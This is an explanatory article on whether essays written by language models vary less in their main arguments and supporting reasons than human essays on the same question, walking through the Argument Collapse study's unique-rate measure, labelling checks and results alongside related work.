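# How varied are the arguments in language-model essays compared with human essays on the same question?

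## What is compared: many essays on one question

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one word or part of a word at a time. Systems built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will write an essay on almost any contested question, and they usually write a different one each time they are asked. To measure how much the essays vary, researchers ask a model the same question many times and collect essays on that question from the same number of people. They then compare how many separate arguments each collection contains, without judging the quality of individual essays.

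The comparison matters in practice because so many people now draft with the same few models. Someone who reads one opinion column cannot tell whether its argument is one of twenty in circulation or the one most writers got from their software. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) raised an early version of this worry, that if millions of users rely on one underlying model, what they publish may drift toward "good but not colorful writing".

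A pool is a set of essays answering the same question, written by several people or by one or more models. Counting the arguments in a pool requires a definition of an argument.

### The parts of an essay

Take the question of whether public libraries should stop charging fines for overdue books. Here is one short, invented answer:

> Public libraries should stop charging overdue fines, because the fines keep away the readers who most need a library. A family that owes forty dollars tends to stop coming rather than pay. My neighbour, who has three children, stayed away for two years over one late picture book. Fines also bring in little money once the library has paid the staff who collect them. Some borrowers will keep books longer, but the library can suspend their cards until they return them. The council should drop fines in its next budget and charge only for books that borrowers never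 return.

The main argument is the overall claim an essay defends and the central reason for it, stated in one sentence. Here, it is that libraries should abolish overdue fines because fines drive away the readers who need libraries most. A supporting reason is a single claim, piece of evidence or qualification that backs the main argument. This essay has three: families in debt stop visiting, fines raise little after costs, and suspending cards can deal with slow borrowers. An example is a particular case that makes a supporting reason concrete, such as the neighbour in this essay. The conclusion is the side the essay takes and any action it recommends, which here is to abolish fines in the next budget and keep the charge for lost books.

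Two essays can share a conclusion but have different main arguments. A second writer might also want the council to abolish fines, but argue that collecting them costs more than they bring in. The main argument and the conclusion are easy to confuse in a single essay, because writers tend to state their position at the start and repeat it at the end.

These definitions come from work on teaching computers to find arguments in text. In *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2016) treated an essay as a tree. The root is the "major claim", which is the author's standpoint. Below it are "claims" for or against that standpoint, and below those are "premises" that give reasons for the claims. Three annotators marked these parts in the same 80 essays. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly.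 Kappa was 0.88 for major claims and 0.83 for premises, but only 0.64 for claims, which annotators often confused with premises.

Readers can usually agree on what an essay is defending, but they have more trouble agreeing on the claims and premises that support it. Studies of essay pools can avoid part of that trouble by treating claims and premises as one category. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this with "sub-arguments", its term for supporting reasons. The category also includes evidence, so an example that is important to an essay's argument can count as a supporting reason.

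### Ten sound essays with two main arguments

Suppose that ten requests to a model about library fines return the ten essays below. They are invented, like the essay above.

| Essay | Opening | Leading supporting reason | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A family that owes forty dollars | Families in debt stop visiting | Abolish fines: they drive away the readers who need libraries most |
| 2 | The founding of the free public library | A penalty undercuts the promise of free access | Same as essay 1 |
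| 3 | A map of blocked library cards | Blocked cards cluster in poor districts | Same as essay 1 |
| 4 | A librarian at the front desk | Staff have to turn away regular visitors over small sums | Same as essay 1 |
| 5 | The fear that borrowers will hoard books | Reminders bring books back and exclude nobody | Same as essay 1 |
| 6 | A museum that dropped its entry fee | Visitors return when a charge disappears | Same as essay 1 |
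| 7 | A pensioner with a late novel | Fear of a debt keeps older readers at home | Same as essay 1 |
| 8 | The waiting list for a bestseller | A small fine hurries books back | Keep small fines with exemptions: libraries need books returned without excluding the poor |
| 9 | A child's first library card | Children cannot choose when a parent drives them to the library | Same as essay 8 |
| 10 | A council budget meeting | Fines pay for some replacements, and staff can waive them in cases of hardship | Same as essay 8 |

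Each of these ten essays could be a good one, and their openings and reasons differ, but they have only two main arguments among them. The first seven essays share one and the last three share the other. Ten essays form 45 pairs, and both essays have the same main argument in 24 of those pairs (21 among the first seven essays and 3 among the last three).

Ten residents of a town might have made other arguments. One might say that fines teach children to keep a promise, another that books come back late because the library buys too few copies, and another that the dispute distracts from branch closures. Someone who read only essay 4 would not notice that these arguments are missing.

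Marking essays one at a time cannot reveal the gap either. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) gave model-written essays to professional raters from the GRE, an American examination for admission to graduate school, without telling them that a machine had written any. On the scale of 0 to 6, where 4 means a competent analysis, 99.5% of the 200 essays by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 4 or higher, as did all 200 by Google's Gemini. The oldest model in the study, the first Llama, averaged only 1.82. Each score applies to a single essay and would be the same even if every other essay on the question made the same argument.

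### How one model produces many essays

A language model writes an essay one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the essay ends. A 350-word essay takes several hundred draws. If the opening words are "Overdue fines" on one request and "When my daughter" on the next, the model computes all later probabilities from different text, and the two essays diverge.

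Temperature controls how random these draws are. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, so repeated essays come out nearly alike. Raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked, and at very high values the text starts to become incoherent. Kim and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Zhong and colleagues chose 0.4, once the default in the web version of ChatGPT, and warn that the same temperature may produce different amounts of randomness in different models.

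Each essay in such a pool normally comes from a separate call to the model, which starts from the same instructions and carries over nothing from earlier essays. For newspaper debates, Kim and colleagues called each model once for every person who had answered the question, so a debate with six human essays also had six from each model. They used default prompting, with instructions that gave the question, a length of about 350 words and a date to write from. If a single call asks for the whole set instead, the earlier essays are part of the model's input when it writes the later ones.

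Random draws are more likely to produce different wording than different arguments. Suppose that, at some setting, 90% of the essays a model could write on library fines have the same main argument. On average, nine out of ten randomly drawn essays will have that argument, and the chance that all ten will is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Even then, no two of the ten need share a sentence, because the same argument can be worded in many ways.

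### Four kinds of variety

People who call model writing "diverse" or "uniform" may mean any of four things, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) measures the variety of words inside a single essay. It uses a question from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, about whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. Four versions of ChatGPT answered it thirty times each, and 240 people also answered it. Each text received six scores, including its length, its number of different words, the amount of repetition within stretches of 50 words, and how evenly it used its vocabulary. Taken together, the ChatGPT texts scored as more diverse than the human texts on all six. But each score is calculated from a single text, so a model could score higher on all six even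 if it wrote the same essay every time.

The library pool illustrates variety among repeated essays from one model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) call the absence of such variety "intra-model repetition". They looked for it by drawing 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Many of the requests were for things much shorter than an essay, such as a motto or a metaphor.

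The same authors use "inter-model homogeneity" for a lack of variety among different models, which can occur with or without a lack of variety within each model. Suppose that each of five models repeats a single argument, different from the other models' arguments. A person who uses only one model sees one argument, while a pool with one essay from each model contains five. Alternatively, each model may range over the same four arguments, so switching models adds no new ones. Kim and colleagues define argument collapse as convergence across models, and for their main comparison under default prompting they first reduce each model's essays to one representative main argument.

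Variety among human writers is the baseline for comparison. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticize Jiang and colleagues for collecting no human responses, because homogeneity is a comparative property. The criticism is fair, and it applies to the library pool too. Two arguments in ten essays may be few, or may be all that the question allows. Ten residents asked whether their town should repair a collapsing bridge may well produce two arguments between them.

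Each person normally contributes one essay, so a pool of human essays shows how much people differ from each other, while a pool from one model shows how much that model's own essays vary. None of these studies asked one person to write many essays on the same question. The uneven comparison is still the useful one if the concern is what happens when many people who would have written their own essays use the same model instead.

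### Who writes the human essays

Some pools of human essays come from published debates. In *Room for Debate*, an online feature, The New York Times invited knowledgeable outside contributors to discuss a question in the news, such as whether a president should be able to block people on Twitter. The magazine *Boston Review* runs forums in which it commissions replies to a lead essay. Kim and colleagues use both. In their collection, the median newspaper response has 352 words and the median forum reply has 1,150, which leaves much more room to develop a case.

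Examination candidates write under tighter conditions, with thirty minutes for the GRE task. Zhong and colleagues drew 100 candidates' essays on each of two GRE questions from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Hidding the Ghostwriters* (2024) compares ordinary student essays with ChatGPT essays on the same eight topics. Stab and Gurevych picked 402 student essays at random from an online forum where learners ask for feedback on their writing. A random selection like this is useful for defining the parts of an essay, but it does not provide many answers to the same question.

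Other researchers pay people to write essays. Padmakumar and He hired 38 writers through the freelance site Upwork and gave them questions such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In one of three conditions, the writers had no help from a model and produced ten essays on each of ten topics. Kendro and colleagues recruited 240 writers on Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Half were native speakers of English and half were not, with equal numbers at four levels of education. Invited experts and candidates given thirty minutes to write are very different writers, which limits how well either group represents human writers in general.

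### Three families of measure

Researchers compare the essays in a pool in three main ways. The first is to match arguments. A person or a model writes down each essay's main argument or supporting reasons, then judges which of these make the same point. The second is to represent each essay as an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. The distance between two embeddings measures how different the essays are. The third is to look for shared wording, usually by counting n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that recur across the pool.

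Two essays can be similar on one of these measures and different on another. Essays 2 and 7 in the library pool have the same main argument but might share almost no phrases. Essays 7 and 8 have different main arguments, yet both could discuss late novels, small fines and waiting readers. Padmakumar and He measured word overlap and embedding similarity on the same essays and also counted distinct key points. They grouped the key points by shared words, so their count of ideas also depended partly on phrasing.

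## Counting how many main arguments a pool contains

Matching arguments across essays is the most direct way to count the different main arguments in a pool, but it is laborious. Kim and colleagues used a language model to do the matching, which let them work at a scale that would be difficult for human readers.

They used 1,039 human essays from 195 newspaper debates and 448 from 61 *Boston Review* forums. They also used 23,381 model essays from GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google), and DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 (from the Chinese companies of the same names). All five models wrote at a temperature of 1.0 and without web search. Only some of the model essays came from default prompting (5,195 for the newspaper debates, five for each human essay). For the others, the researchers asked for variety or gave the model a position to defend.

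The researchers kept only debates from the newspaper's archive that had at least three responses of 50 words or more and a question whose sensible answer would not change within about a year. On a fast-changing question, a recent model might disagree with a writer from 2012 only because circumstances had changed. Two language models screened the questions, and the researchers dropped any that either model marked as fast-changing. They then sampled 195 of the remaining debates over a broad range of topics, 97 with two clear sides and 98 open-ended.

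### From essays to matching arguments

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a lighter model than the Google model that wrote essays, was given each essay with its question and summarized the essay's central claim in one sentence. It then compared these sentences in pairs, only within the same question, so nine essays on a question make 36 pairs. It gave each pair one of four labels. For each label, Kim and colleagues give an example on which the model and the human checkers agreed.

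| Label | Rule | Example pair |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Same position and same essential claim, in whatever words | Internet-connected devices: both essays want manufacturers and regulators to build in security and to be open about data |
| Strong overlap | Same core proposal, with additions on one or both sides | Overfishing: both want to shift demand to less damaging species, and one adds science-based regulation |
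| Weak overlap | Same general stance, but a different central reason or proposal | Veganism: one holds that a well-planned vegan diet suits most people, the other that bodies differ too much for it to suit everyone |
| Different | Opposed or unrelated positions | Trading in emission permits: one calls it ineffective and unfair to developing countries, the other the only feasible way to make large cuts |

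Two arguments overlap substantially, and count as the same argument, if the pair has either of the top two labels. This threshold is fairly generous. The overfishing pair counts as a match even though the writers disagree about something that matters to the question. One relies partly on transparency in the seafood market, while the other thinks the eco-labels on popular fish are flawed.

The boundary is hardest to draw when two essays make the same proposal for different reasons. In the two cases for abolishing library fines, one reason is that fines drive away poor readers, and the other is that they cost more to collect than they bring in. The instructions to the labelling model put a shared core proposal under strong overlap, and a shared stance with different central reasons under weak overlap. The library pair fits both descriptions, so its label depends largely on the one-sentence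 summaries. If each summary mentioned only the abolition of fines, the model would have to call the pair equivalent.

### The unique rate

An argument is unique if it matches no other argument in the sample. The share of unique arguments in a pool, the simplest measure of variety, depends on the pool's size, because each argument has more possible matches when there are more essays. A debate with nine writers would look more repetitive than one with four, even if the writers were equally inventive.

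Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the share that they would expect in random samples of one fixed size. Let n be the number of arguments in the pool and m the sample size. For each argument, let d be the number of other arguments in the pool that match it. The unique rate is then the average, over all n arguments, of

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. The second term counts every possible set of companions for the argument in a sample of size m. The first term counts only the sets that contain none of its matches. The ratio is therefore the probability that the argument meets no match.

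For example, a pool might contain six essays, two of which share a main argument while the other four each have their own. At a sample size of 5, each of those four is always unique, so it contributes 1. When one of the matching pair is in the sample, it is unique only if the essay left out is its match. The chance of that is 1 in 5, so each of the pair contributes 0.2. The unique rate is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 6, or 73.3%. At a sample size of 6, the sample always includes both essays in the pair, so the rate for the same six essays falls to 4 ÷ 6, or 66.7%.

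The correction also raises the actual share of human main arguments that are unique, from 61.9% when every human writer in each newspaper debate is included to 65.3% when the sample size is capped at five. The cap matches the number of models in the comparison group. In debates with only three or four human writers, the sample size drops to that number.

### The results under default prompting

The figure was 65.3% for human writers and 3.4% for the models. In a sample of five, a little over three people on average made an argument that none of the other four made, while there was one such model in about one debate out of six.

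The gap was a little smaller in the *Boston Review* forums, where 78.6% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'. The human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. Kim and colleagues describe the main arguments in these longer replies as more fine-grained, which would make matches harder to find in both groups.

In the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' arguments overlapped substantially with the main argument of at least one human writer on the same question. The other 23% were not necessarily new, since a typical debate had only five or six human writers, and a seventh might well have made the same argument. The unique rate was low because the five models tended to produce the same argument, usually one that a person could easily have made.

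### Agreement between models and repetition within one

The 3.4% measures agreement between models, not how much one model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, because Kim and colleagues kept only one representative main argument from each model per debate. This reduced the 5,195 default essays to 975 arguments, five for each of the 195 debates.

According to the appendix, for their smaller analysis of supporting reasons, the researchers grouped each model's essays by equivalent main arguments and chose the most central essay in the largest group to represent the model. They probably chose representatives for the main comparison in the same way. If so, they counted only each model's most common argument and left out its rarer ones, while counting whatever each human writer happened to argue.

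An invented case shows how much this could matter. Five models each write six essays on a question. Four of each model's essays make the same argument, which all five models share. The other two make a second argument, which no other model uses. The thirty essays then contain six main arguments. The five representatives all make the shared argument, so their unique rate is 0. If one essay is instead drawn at random from each model, each essay has a one-in-three chance of making its model's own argument, and the unique rate averages about 34%.

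If each model always made its most common argument, random draws and representatives would give the same result, and the 3.4% would describe both. We can't tell from the article or its appendix which case is closer to the truth, because Kim and colleagues don't report how often a model repeats its own main argument under default prompting. They do report this for diversity prompting, which asks for a set of varied essays in one call. The missing figure should be easy to calculate, since they say they release the model essays and the labels for pairs of arguments.

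It would be useful to compare single essays drawn at random from each model. If five people each ask a different model for an essay, each gets one random draw, which may not be typical of that model, and their readers would see the variety among those five essays. The published comparison shows that the models' most typical answers are nearly the same. That is strong evidence that different companies' products agree, but it probably overstates how uniform a pile of individually requested essays would be.

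### The cleanliness debate

Kim and colleagues illustrate the pattern with the debate "Are Americans Too Obsessed With Cleanliness?", which had nine human writers. All five representatives made the same argument, that Americans should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but give up a "neurotic pursuit of total sterility" encouraged by social anxiety and marketing. Two of the human writers argued much the same.

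One of the two may have been Ruchi Gupta, a professor of paediatrics at Northwestern University. In *There's Such a Thing as 'Too Clean'*, first published in The New York Times, Gupta (2013) recalled her parents' saying "Everything in moderation" and asked whether Americans had forgotten it when it comes to cleanliness. The essay was probably part of this debate, because a radio programme about the essay, KUOW's *Are Americans Too Obsessed With Cleanliness?* (2013), had the same title as the debate. Kim and colleagues do not name the writers behind each argument, so including Gupta is a guess.

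Gupta's essay does show that two essays can match at this level and still give different reasons. She feared that children who avoid all dirt end up with fewer useful bacteria in the gut, and that their immune systems then react against harmless food. She added that both her children have allergies. An essay that blamed soap advertisements and social embarrassment could also call for moderation without mentioning any of that biology.

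Five other arguments in the published example had one human writer each:

- The country should teach and enforce hand-washing better, because it saves lives.
- The obsession began with social conditions in the nineteenth century, and advertising that plays on people's anxieties keeps it going.
- Standards of hygiene differ between cultures, and the differences cause misunderstandings.
- Strict control of suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting its mess.
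- Religious rituals of purification are a search for the sacred, and psychology alone cannot explain them.

No model had any of these as its representative argument. At a sample size of five, the unique rate in this debate is 0% for the models. The published example accounts for seven of the nine writers, so the human rate is 89% if the other two each had an argument of their own, or 78% if they shared one.

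The wording of the question may explain part of the models' agreement. ArtsJournal's *Why Are Americans Obsessed With Germs?*, a notice that sent readers to the debate, quotes the newspaper's introduction. In it, the newspaper says that Americans take hygiene further than the rest of the world, asks what makes them so eager to be clean, and ends with "Is it noble and healthy, or should we relax a little?" All five models argued very nearly that Americans should relax a little. The human writers worked from the same debate question, but some of them wrote about the causes, or about religion and the suburbs.

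The models' instructions may also have discouraged such detours. The default prompt told them to engage directly with the specific issue and to ground the essay in evidence and reasoning. An essay about grace and untidiness in the suburbs does not obviously do either. Kim and colleagues did not run the default condition without these instructions, so it is unclear how much of the gap the instructions explain.

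A question can shape the answers even more strongly. Another debate in the study asked what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, and each of the five representatives named one gain and one loss. Because the question asks for both, this shared form is weak evidence that the essays are alike. The specific gain and loss they chose, which the question leaves open, are better evidence. All five chose modernized government services as the gain and damage to democratic accountability or independent regulation as the loss. Among the human writers, one argued that the technology industry's lack of demographic diversity leaves it blind to many citizens' needs. Another was sceptical of the industry's campaign for more visas for skilled foreign workers. A third thought the industry's influence was no different from that of other innovative industries.

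### Counting the arguments in circulation

The unique rate is the share of arguments with no match. It does not measure how many different arguments a pool contains, so two pools with the same unique rate can differ in that number.

The effective number of arguments is a measure of the second kind. Let p be the share of essays that make a given argument. The Shannon entropy is the sum of −p ln(p) over all the arguments, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is higher when it is harder to predict which argument a randomly chosen essay will make. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy converts it into a count, which is the effective number. If k arguments are equally common, the effective number is k. If one argument dominates, the effective number drops toward 1, even if there are many rare ones.

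In one invented pool of ten essays, five arguments appear twice each. In another, eight essays share one argument and the remaining two each have an argument of their own. The library pool, split seven and three, is a useful third case.

| Pool of ten essays | Unique rate, sample size 10 | Unique rate, sample size 5 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five arguments, two essays each | 0% | 55.6% | 5.0 |
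| Split of 8, 1 and 1 | 20% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Library fines, split of 7 and 3 | 0% | 8.3% | 1.8 |

Most readers would call the pool with five evenly spread arguments the most varied, and its effective number is higher than the lopsided pool's, at 5.0 against 1.9. But the unique rate ranks these two pools in the opposite order when the sample size is ten. The five-argument pool scores 0 because each argument appears exactly twice, while the lopsided pool scores 20% because two of its arguments appear only once. The library pool, which has only two arguments, also scores 0 at that sample size.

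The reversal depends on the sample size. In a random sample of five, the other essay with the same argument is often missing, so the evenly spread pool rises to 55.6%, well above the lopsided one. With these two pools, the order is wrong only for samples of nine or ten. Kim and colleagues use samples of at most five when they compare main arguments under default prompting, so this reversal does not affect the 65.3% and the 3.4%.

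Their figure for the models is also ambiguous, though less so. Five representatives have a unique rate of 0 whether all five make the same argument or three make one and two make another. The effective number of arguments would be 1 in the first case and almost 2 in the second. A rate of 3.4% therefore means that the five models nearly always had one or two main arguments between them. In the cleanliness debate, for example, all five made the same main argument.

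Kim and colleagues report a unique rate rather than an effective number, which has a practical advantage. Calculating an effective number requires sorting arguments into groups to find each group's share, and substantial overlap does not sort them cleanly. An argument may match a second, and the second a third, while the first and third do not match. In their tests on supporting reasons, when the first argument overlapped substantially with the second and the second with the third, the first and third also did so in only 64% of cases. A researcher who groups all arguments connected by a chain of matches will therefore find fewer arguments than one who requires every member of a group to match every other. The unique rate needs no groups because it only requires knowing whether an argument has any match in the sample.

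### How reliable the labels are

Everything so far depends on the labels that Gemini 3 Flash Preview assigned. To check them, two members of the research team independently labelled 100 pairs of main arguments. They chose the same one of the four labels for 72% of the pairs (kappa 0.61) and agreed on whether the arguments overlap substantially for 90% (kappa 0.80). Only the judgment about substantial overlap affects the unique rate. The model agreed with each of them on that judgment for 93% of the pairs, and it matched their exact labels for 69% and 63%.

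On the boundary that matters, the labeling model's labels were as close to each person's as the two people's were to each other. Random mistakes at that rate could not produce the gap between human and model arguments. If the labeling model mislabeled 7% of pairs at random, a human argument that truly matched none of four others would be labeled unique only about 75% of the time (0.93^4). A model argument that truly matched all four would be labeled unique only if the labeling model missed every match, which would happen about once in 40,000 cases. Random errors would therefore lower the measured share of unique arguments considerably for people and hardly raise it for models.

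A systematic error would be more serious, and the checks do not rule one out. A member of Kim and colleagues' team checked the one-sentence summaries of 30 essays and found that all 30 matched the essays, but those essays were all written by people. If the summarizing model tends to reduce different model-written essays to the same balanced sentence, that test would not detect it, and the labelling step would then find matches that a reader of the full essays might dispute. The Silicon Valley debate may show this problem. Kim and colleagues point out that all five of the models' arguments open with the word "While", but the summarizing model wrote those sentences, so the shared opening could come from the summarizing rather than the essays.

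Another doubt arises because a Gemini model wrote the summaries and labelled the pairs, and a Gemini model also wrote a fifth of the default essays. The labelling model did not score essays for quality, so the usual worry that a model favours its own family's writing applies less directly. It might still be more likely to label two phrasings as the same argument when they are familiar, and people's arguments are less familiar to it. The agreement on 100 pairs is evidence against a large effect, though Kim and colleagues do not report results separately for human and model pairs.

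Two modest checks would remove most of this doubt. People could write the one-sentence summaries for a few dozen model essays without seeing the automatic ones, and a model from a company with no essays in the pool could relabel a sample of the pairs. The 62-percentage-point gap is so wide that it would probably remain after both checks, though its exact size might change.

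## Supporting reasons and examples when the main argument is the same

In the invented library pool, the seven essays that share a main argument each lead with a different supporting reason. If real model essays varied this much, a shared main argument would matter less, because a reader would still find new reasons in later essays.

Counting all the reasons in human essays and model essays would not show which group varies its reasons more, because reasons depend on the claim they support. A writer who wants to abolish library fines because they cost too much to collect will discuss staff time and payment charges, but a writer who thinks fines teach children to keep promises will not. Suppose people make four main arguments on a question, models make only one, and each argument always comes with its own four reasons. The human essays then contain 16 reasons and the model essays contain 4,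 although neither group varies its reasons for a given argument. To separate variety in reasons from variety in main arguments, researchers need to compare human and model essays that defend the same claim.

### Finding debates where people and models agree

Kim and colleagues found 16 suitable debates among the 195 from the newspaper. A debate had to meet four conditions, with substantial overlap between main arguments counting as a match:

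- Matches connect the representative essays of all five models.
- Matches connect at least three human writers with one another.
- Each of those writers matches at least two of the five model representatives.
- Under diversity prompting, every model wrote at least one essay that matches one of those writers.

The 16 debates include 62 human essays and 80 default essays, one from each model in each debate. Half of the debates have only three qualifying human writers, and the largest has seven. The subjects include wildfires, surrogacy, purebred dogs, postpartum depression and the basketball rim. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had also labelled the main arguments, listed the supporting reasons in each essay and gave each pair of reasons one of the same four labels, from equivalent to different. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen reasons against their source essays. They traced 47 directly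 to a passage and judged the other three to be light paraphrases.

A default model essay contains almost as many supporting reasons as a human essay, 4.4 on average compared with 4.6. Any difference in variety must therefore come from how often essays repeat each other's reasons.

Only about one debate in twelve meets the four conditions. In these debates, all five models agree and at least three people agree with them. Writers with unusual main arguments are dropped, and they may well have had unusual reasons too, so the remaining human essays are probably more alike than those in the full collection. The results also don't show how reasons vary in debates where people and models defend different claims.

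However, writers grouped under the same main argument may still argue somewhat different things. A chain of matches can put two writers in the same group even if their arguments do not match each other, and two arguments that overlap strongly can count as a match even if one includes a proposal that the other leaves out. If the people in a group differ in these details more than the models do, some of the extra variety in people's reasons still comes from their main arguments. Kim and colleagues could test this by keeping only essays whose main arguments are equivalent, although this might leave very few debates to compare.

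### How often another essay gives the same reason

The unique rate is calculated as it is for main arguments, except that each essay contributes several reasons and a reason can match only reasons in other essays. The researchers used the same sample size for every group within a debate, then averaged the rates over the 16 debates. The table gives the results under two definitions of a match and includes two tests of position-guided prompting, in which a model writes on behalf of a particular person.

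| Essays compared | Unique reasons, counting substantial overlap as a match | Unique reasons, counting only equivalent reasons as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Five models, default prompting | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Five models, diversity prompting | 22.9% | 81.0% |
| Five models, all guided by the same writer | 6.8% | 56.4% |
| One model, guided by different writers | 18.4% | 72.7% |

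When essays share a main argument and substantial overlap counts as a match, 41.0% of human reasons are unique, compared with 9.1% of the models' reasons under default prompting. More than half of the human reasons therefore also match another person's.

The strength of this result depends on how a match is defined. In an invented example from the labelling instructions, one essay objects that electric scooters on the pavement block the ramps that wheelchair users need. Another makes the same objection but also mentions parents with pushchairs. Under the instructions, this is strong overlap, so the looser analysis counts the two reasons as one and the stricter analysis counts them as two.

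With the stricter definition, the gap between people and models under default prompting is 34 percentage points, close to the 32 points under the looser one. But the share of the models' reasons that have a match in another model's essay drops to about 39%, so most of their reasons are unique. Models therefore repeat reasons more than people do under either definition, but they repeat nearly all of them only if strong overlap counts as repetition.

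Neither definition is clearly right. The second scooter essay offers little to a reader who wants new considerations, which is a reason to prefer the looser definition. The stricter definition preserves differences of detail, but it relies on telling equivalent reasons from strongly overlapping ones. The people who checked the labels for main arguments found such neighbouring labels the hardest to separate. Kim and colleagues describe no similar check of the labels for supporting reasons, so these percentages deserve more caution than the ones for main arguments.

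The longer *Boston Review* replies give a similar result. In 16 forums, with 60 human and 70 default essays, 42.2% of the human reasons were unique, compared with 16.3% of the models'. With the stricter definition, the rates were 89.8% and 56.8%. This test is weaker than the one on newspaper debates. Few forums could meet the four conditions, so the researchers instead took the largest group of people who agreed with each other and, separately, the largest group of models that did. In some forums the two groups may defend different claims, and one claim may have a wider range of possible supporting reasons than the other.

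Diversity prompting raised the rate in the newspaper debates from 9.1% to 22.9%, a little over half the human figure. The researchers calculated this rate by taking one essay from each model's varied set, using only essays that matched the human group's main argument, and averaging over all possible combinations. The rate therefore measures differences between models. Each model writes without access to the other four models' essays, so two models can each produce a varied set and still give many of the same reasons. The researchers did not label pairs of reasons from the same model's set, so someone who asks one model for six varied essays might find more or less variety than 22.9% suggests.

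### Giving a model one writer's position

Perhaps models repeat reasons because the prompt doesn't say who is arguing. A fisheries scientist and a restaurant owner may both want to protect a species, but each would draw on different experience. Position-guided prompting gives a model the question, a one-sentence summary of the main argument made by a human writer in the debate, an anonymized description of the writer's background, and the writer's tone, but not the writer's supporting reasons. The model must stay faithful to the main argument and write as that person would.

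In one test, Kim and colleagues gave all five models the same writer's position, and only 6.8% of the reasons in the resulting essays were unique. The researchers take this as confirmation that such guidance anchors models to the assigned perspective. The confirmation is weak, because only 9.1% of the reasons were unique without any guidance. Models that ignored the writer's background and tone could have produced much the same figure.

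In the other, more informative test, one model wrote on behalf of each person in the group. On average, 18.4% of the model's reasons were unique, less than half the 41.0% for the people themselves. The model's share ranged from 15.3% for GPT-5.5 to 22.2% for MiniMax M2.7.

This figure measures repetition within one model, unlike the default rate of 9.1%. There is no matching figure for one model answering repeatedly without guidance, so we can't tell how much of the 18.4% comes from the writers' positions and how much would appear anyway through random sampling.

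Under default prompting, 37% to 44% of a human writer's reasons, depending on the model, substantially overlapped with a reason somewhere in that model's essays on the same debate. With position-guided prompting, the range was 44% to 47%. Gemini gained the most, about nine percentage points, while GPT-5.5 gained half a point. When the essays were pooled and overlap was measured in both directions, position-guided prompting produced no gain (43.8% before and 42.9% after). In that pooled comparison, the overlap rose slightly, from 9.7% to 12.8%, when only equivalent reasons were counted.

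The small gains are not very surprising, because the guidance contains so little. In the cleanliness debate, a description of Ruchi Gupta as a professor of paediatrics might lead a model to write about immune systems, but it would not include the fact that both her children have allergies. A stronger test would supply a page of notes on what the writer had seen or worked on, without the essay itself. Missing information would explain much of the gap if the model then gave varied reasons. If it still gave the usual ones, the gap would have to come from how the model chooses among the reasons available to it.

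### Named cases and general principles

To see which reasons recur, Kim and colleagues pooled the human and default model reasons in each debate and grouped equivalent ones. Of the human reasons, 85.5% belonged to no group, compared with 46.6% of the default model reasons. These shares are lower than the strict unique rates in the table, partly because a human reason no longer counts as unique if a model gives an equivalent one.

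Another 46.3% of the models' reasons fell into groups in which models supplied at least 70% of the members. Of the 69 groups in total, 50 consisted mostly of model reasons, 6 consisted mostly of human reasons, and 13 were mixed. Models had somewhat more opportunity to form groups because each debate had five model essays and an average of just under four human essays, but that difference is small compared with the ratio of 50 to 6.

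When the researchers compared the content of the reasons, they concluded that people more often name a particular case or a concrete measure, while models more often use general principles, unnamed research and balanced statements that commit to little. In the cybersecurity debate, for example, a person and a model gave different reasons that could support the same rule. The person argued that companies could prevent attacks with cheap measures such as complex passwords and frequent software patches. The model, MiniMax, wrote that security failures create "significant externalities", meaning that the damage from a breach spreads beyond the company responsible for it.

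Most of the researchers' other examples come from different debates, which makes them harder to compare. A person cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of poor flood protection, while Claude wrote that "research indicates" that sex offenders reoffend less than other felons, without naming any research. But a storm is a natural example in a debate about coastal property, and most people would cite studies in one about recidivism. The labels "concrete" and "abstract" can also be hard to accept. The researchers class a person's call for cycle lanes physically separated from cars as a concrete solution and GPT-5.5's call for crime laboratories independent of the police as an abstract one, although an inspector could verify either change.

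A language model, again Gemini 3 Flash Preview, produced the contrasts behind these conclusions. In two of its three tasks, it was given human and model reasons labelled "Set A" and "Set B", in random order and with no indication of who wrote them. One task compared groups of repeated reasons, which was possible in only six debates. The other compared reasons that nobody had repeated, in all 16. In the third task, it was not told about any human reasons. It was given only 26 larger groups, made up mostly of model reasons, and asked to describe what they had in common.

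Hiding the source was a sensible precaution, but the judge was told to give two to four recurring contrasts each time, and a judge told to find contrasts will usually find some, even between similar sets. Kim and colleagues describe a plausible difference, but they do not measure its size or count how many reasons on each side name a case. They also report no check of these contrasts by people.

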